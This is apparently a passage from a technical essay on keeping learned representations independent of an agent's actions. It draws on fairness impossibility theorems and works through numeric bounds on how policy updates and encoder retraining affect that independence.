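The argument doesn't apply if the tasks are identical or exact opposites, such as predicting repayment and predicting default. The 2021 paper does not account for opposites, and Lechner and Ben-David add that case in the 2022 version. This theorem matters less for agents than the parity theorem, because equalised odds isn't a useful condition when the "group" is an action that causes the outcome.

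### Why published methods still succeed

The methods that produce fair representations solve an easier problem, because their designers have data from the distribution on which they later measure fairness. Methods for equalised odds also use the task's labels. The theorems contradict only the broader hope of Zemel and colleagues that a representation would make any classifier later trained on it fair.

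Shen and colleagues show that if the distribution stays the same, and Z is nearly independent of the attribute and predicts a label well, then every prediction of that label from Z approximately satisfies seven measures of fairness. The designer doesn't need to know the label in advance. But if the label and the attribute are correlated, Z can't be both fully independent of the attribute and a perfect predictor of the label.

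### The policy is part of the distribution

Lechner and colleagues write about people and classifiers, and applying their theorem on parity to agents is an extension of their work. The step is short. Among the cases where an agent took action a, the distribution of situations is

P(x|a) = P(x) · π(a|x) / P(a)

where π is the policy. If the policy changes, the situations that go with each action change too, even if the world stays the same. For any encoder whose output varies, there is a policy that makes Z reveal the action completely. The agent only has to take action 1 when Z has one particular value and action 0 otherwise.

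Less extreme changes also break the independence. In the earlier example with three equally likely states, the agent takes action 1 with probability 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 when C is 0, 1 and 2, and the feature "C equals 1" is independent of the action. Suppose the agent then learns to take action 1 with probability 0.4 instead of 0.8 when C is 2. It still takes action 1 with probability 0.5 when C is 1, but its average probability over the other two states is now (0.2 + 0.4)/2 = 0.3. The encoder hasn't changed, but its output now contains about 0.03 bits of information about the action.

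When a new agent acts at random, every summary of the situation is independent of its action. As the agent learns to respond to the facts a summary contains, that summary tends to lose its independence.

Using Z to choose actions can destroy its independence from them. If an agent scores its options from Z and picks the best one, its action is a function of Z. H(A|Z) is then zero and I(Z;A) equals H(A), so Z can be independent of the action only if the agent always does the same thing. Retraining the encoder doesn't fix this, because the agent's next choices will depend on the new Z. If Z is the only information the agent acts on, exact independence can last only if the agent's action probabilities are the same for every value of Z.

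### Small policy updates

Independence may approximately hold if the policy changes slowly. *Fairness Transferability Subject to Bounded Distribution Shift* (2022) proves limits on how much demographic parity can change when the mix of inputs shifts by a limited amount. Parity is most sensitive when the rate of positive predictions is close to one half.

A similar limit for agents follows from the formula for P(x|a). Suppose Z is independent of the action and has a certain value in a share c of all cases. An update then changes the probability of action a by at most δ in any situation, while the situations remain as common as before. Among the cases with action a, the share with that value of Z moves by

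Σ_x P(x) · (1[x has this Z] − c) · (change in π(a|x)) / P(a)

where P(a) is the new overall probability of the action. The term in the first brackets has an average size of 2c(1 − c), so the share moves by at most 2c(1 − c) · δ / P(a).

With c = 0.5 and δ = 0.01, this limit is 0.01 for an action the agent takes half the time. For an action it takes 1% of the time, the limit is 0.5, so a single update could make Z strongly dependent on the action. Small changes can also add up over many updates.

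### Retraining after every update

One remedy is to retrain the encoder whenever the policy changes. Asiaee and Aryan restore parity in classifiers of people by estimating the new shares of positive cases from unlabelled data and then adjusting the classifier's thresholds. Agents have an advantage over such classifiers because an engineer who knows an agent's new policy could apply its probabilities to stored situations and retrain the encoder before the agent acts. This works for single decisions. Over a longer task, the new policy also changes which situations arise, so the encoder would need new experience.

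Retraining changes what Z means. After the policy in the three-valued example changes, the best independent feature gives one output whenever C is 1 and in 80% of the cases where C is 0, and another output otherwise. It keeps 0.73 bits of information about C, down from 0.92. A value estimator trained on the old feature, which indicated whether C equals 1, would have to be retrained as well.

The better erasure methods are slow. MANCE takes about eight minutes to erase one concept on a modern graphics processor, so erasing the action again after each of 10,000 policy updates would take about 55 days. Avitan and colleagues expect that a better implementation would be several times faster. LEACE takes seconds but removes only linear traces. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* finds that when an engineer repeats a linear erasure throughout training, the network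 strengthens the nonlinear trace.

Reusing old records saves time but can hide a dependence between the representation and the action. Suppose half the records come from a policy that takes action 1 with probability 0.8 when C is present and 0.2 when it is absent, and half from a policy with these probabilities reversed. C strongly predicts the action under either policy, but is independent of it in the combined records. An encoder trained on those records could therefore pass C on unchanged.

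Frequent retraining may also be unstable. Elazar and Goldberg's encoders became hard to train when the adversary had too much weight, even though the training data never changed. An agent's data change with its policy, and the policy changes with the value estimates that come from the encoder. Counterfactual credit assignment already trains its hindsight summary alongside a changing policy, and its results varied widely between runs in Kim and colleagues' tests.

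However, hindsight statistics need to be independent of the action only within each situation, which is easier to maintain. The probability of a hindsight statistic given the situation and the action doesn't depend on how often the agent takes that action. For example, a teammate's ability remains independent of a player's move however the player's habits change. Asiaee and Aryan have a similar result for equalised odds, where error rates among people with the same label stay equal when the labels become more or less common in a group. The independence can still fail if the statistic includes the agent's own later actions, if the policy starts to use information missing from the recorded situation, or if the agent begins to take actions it never took during training.
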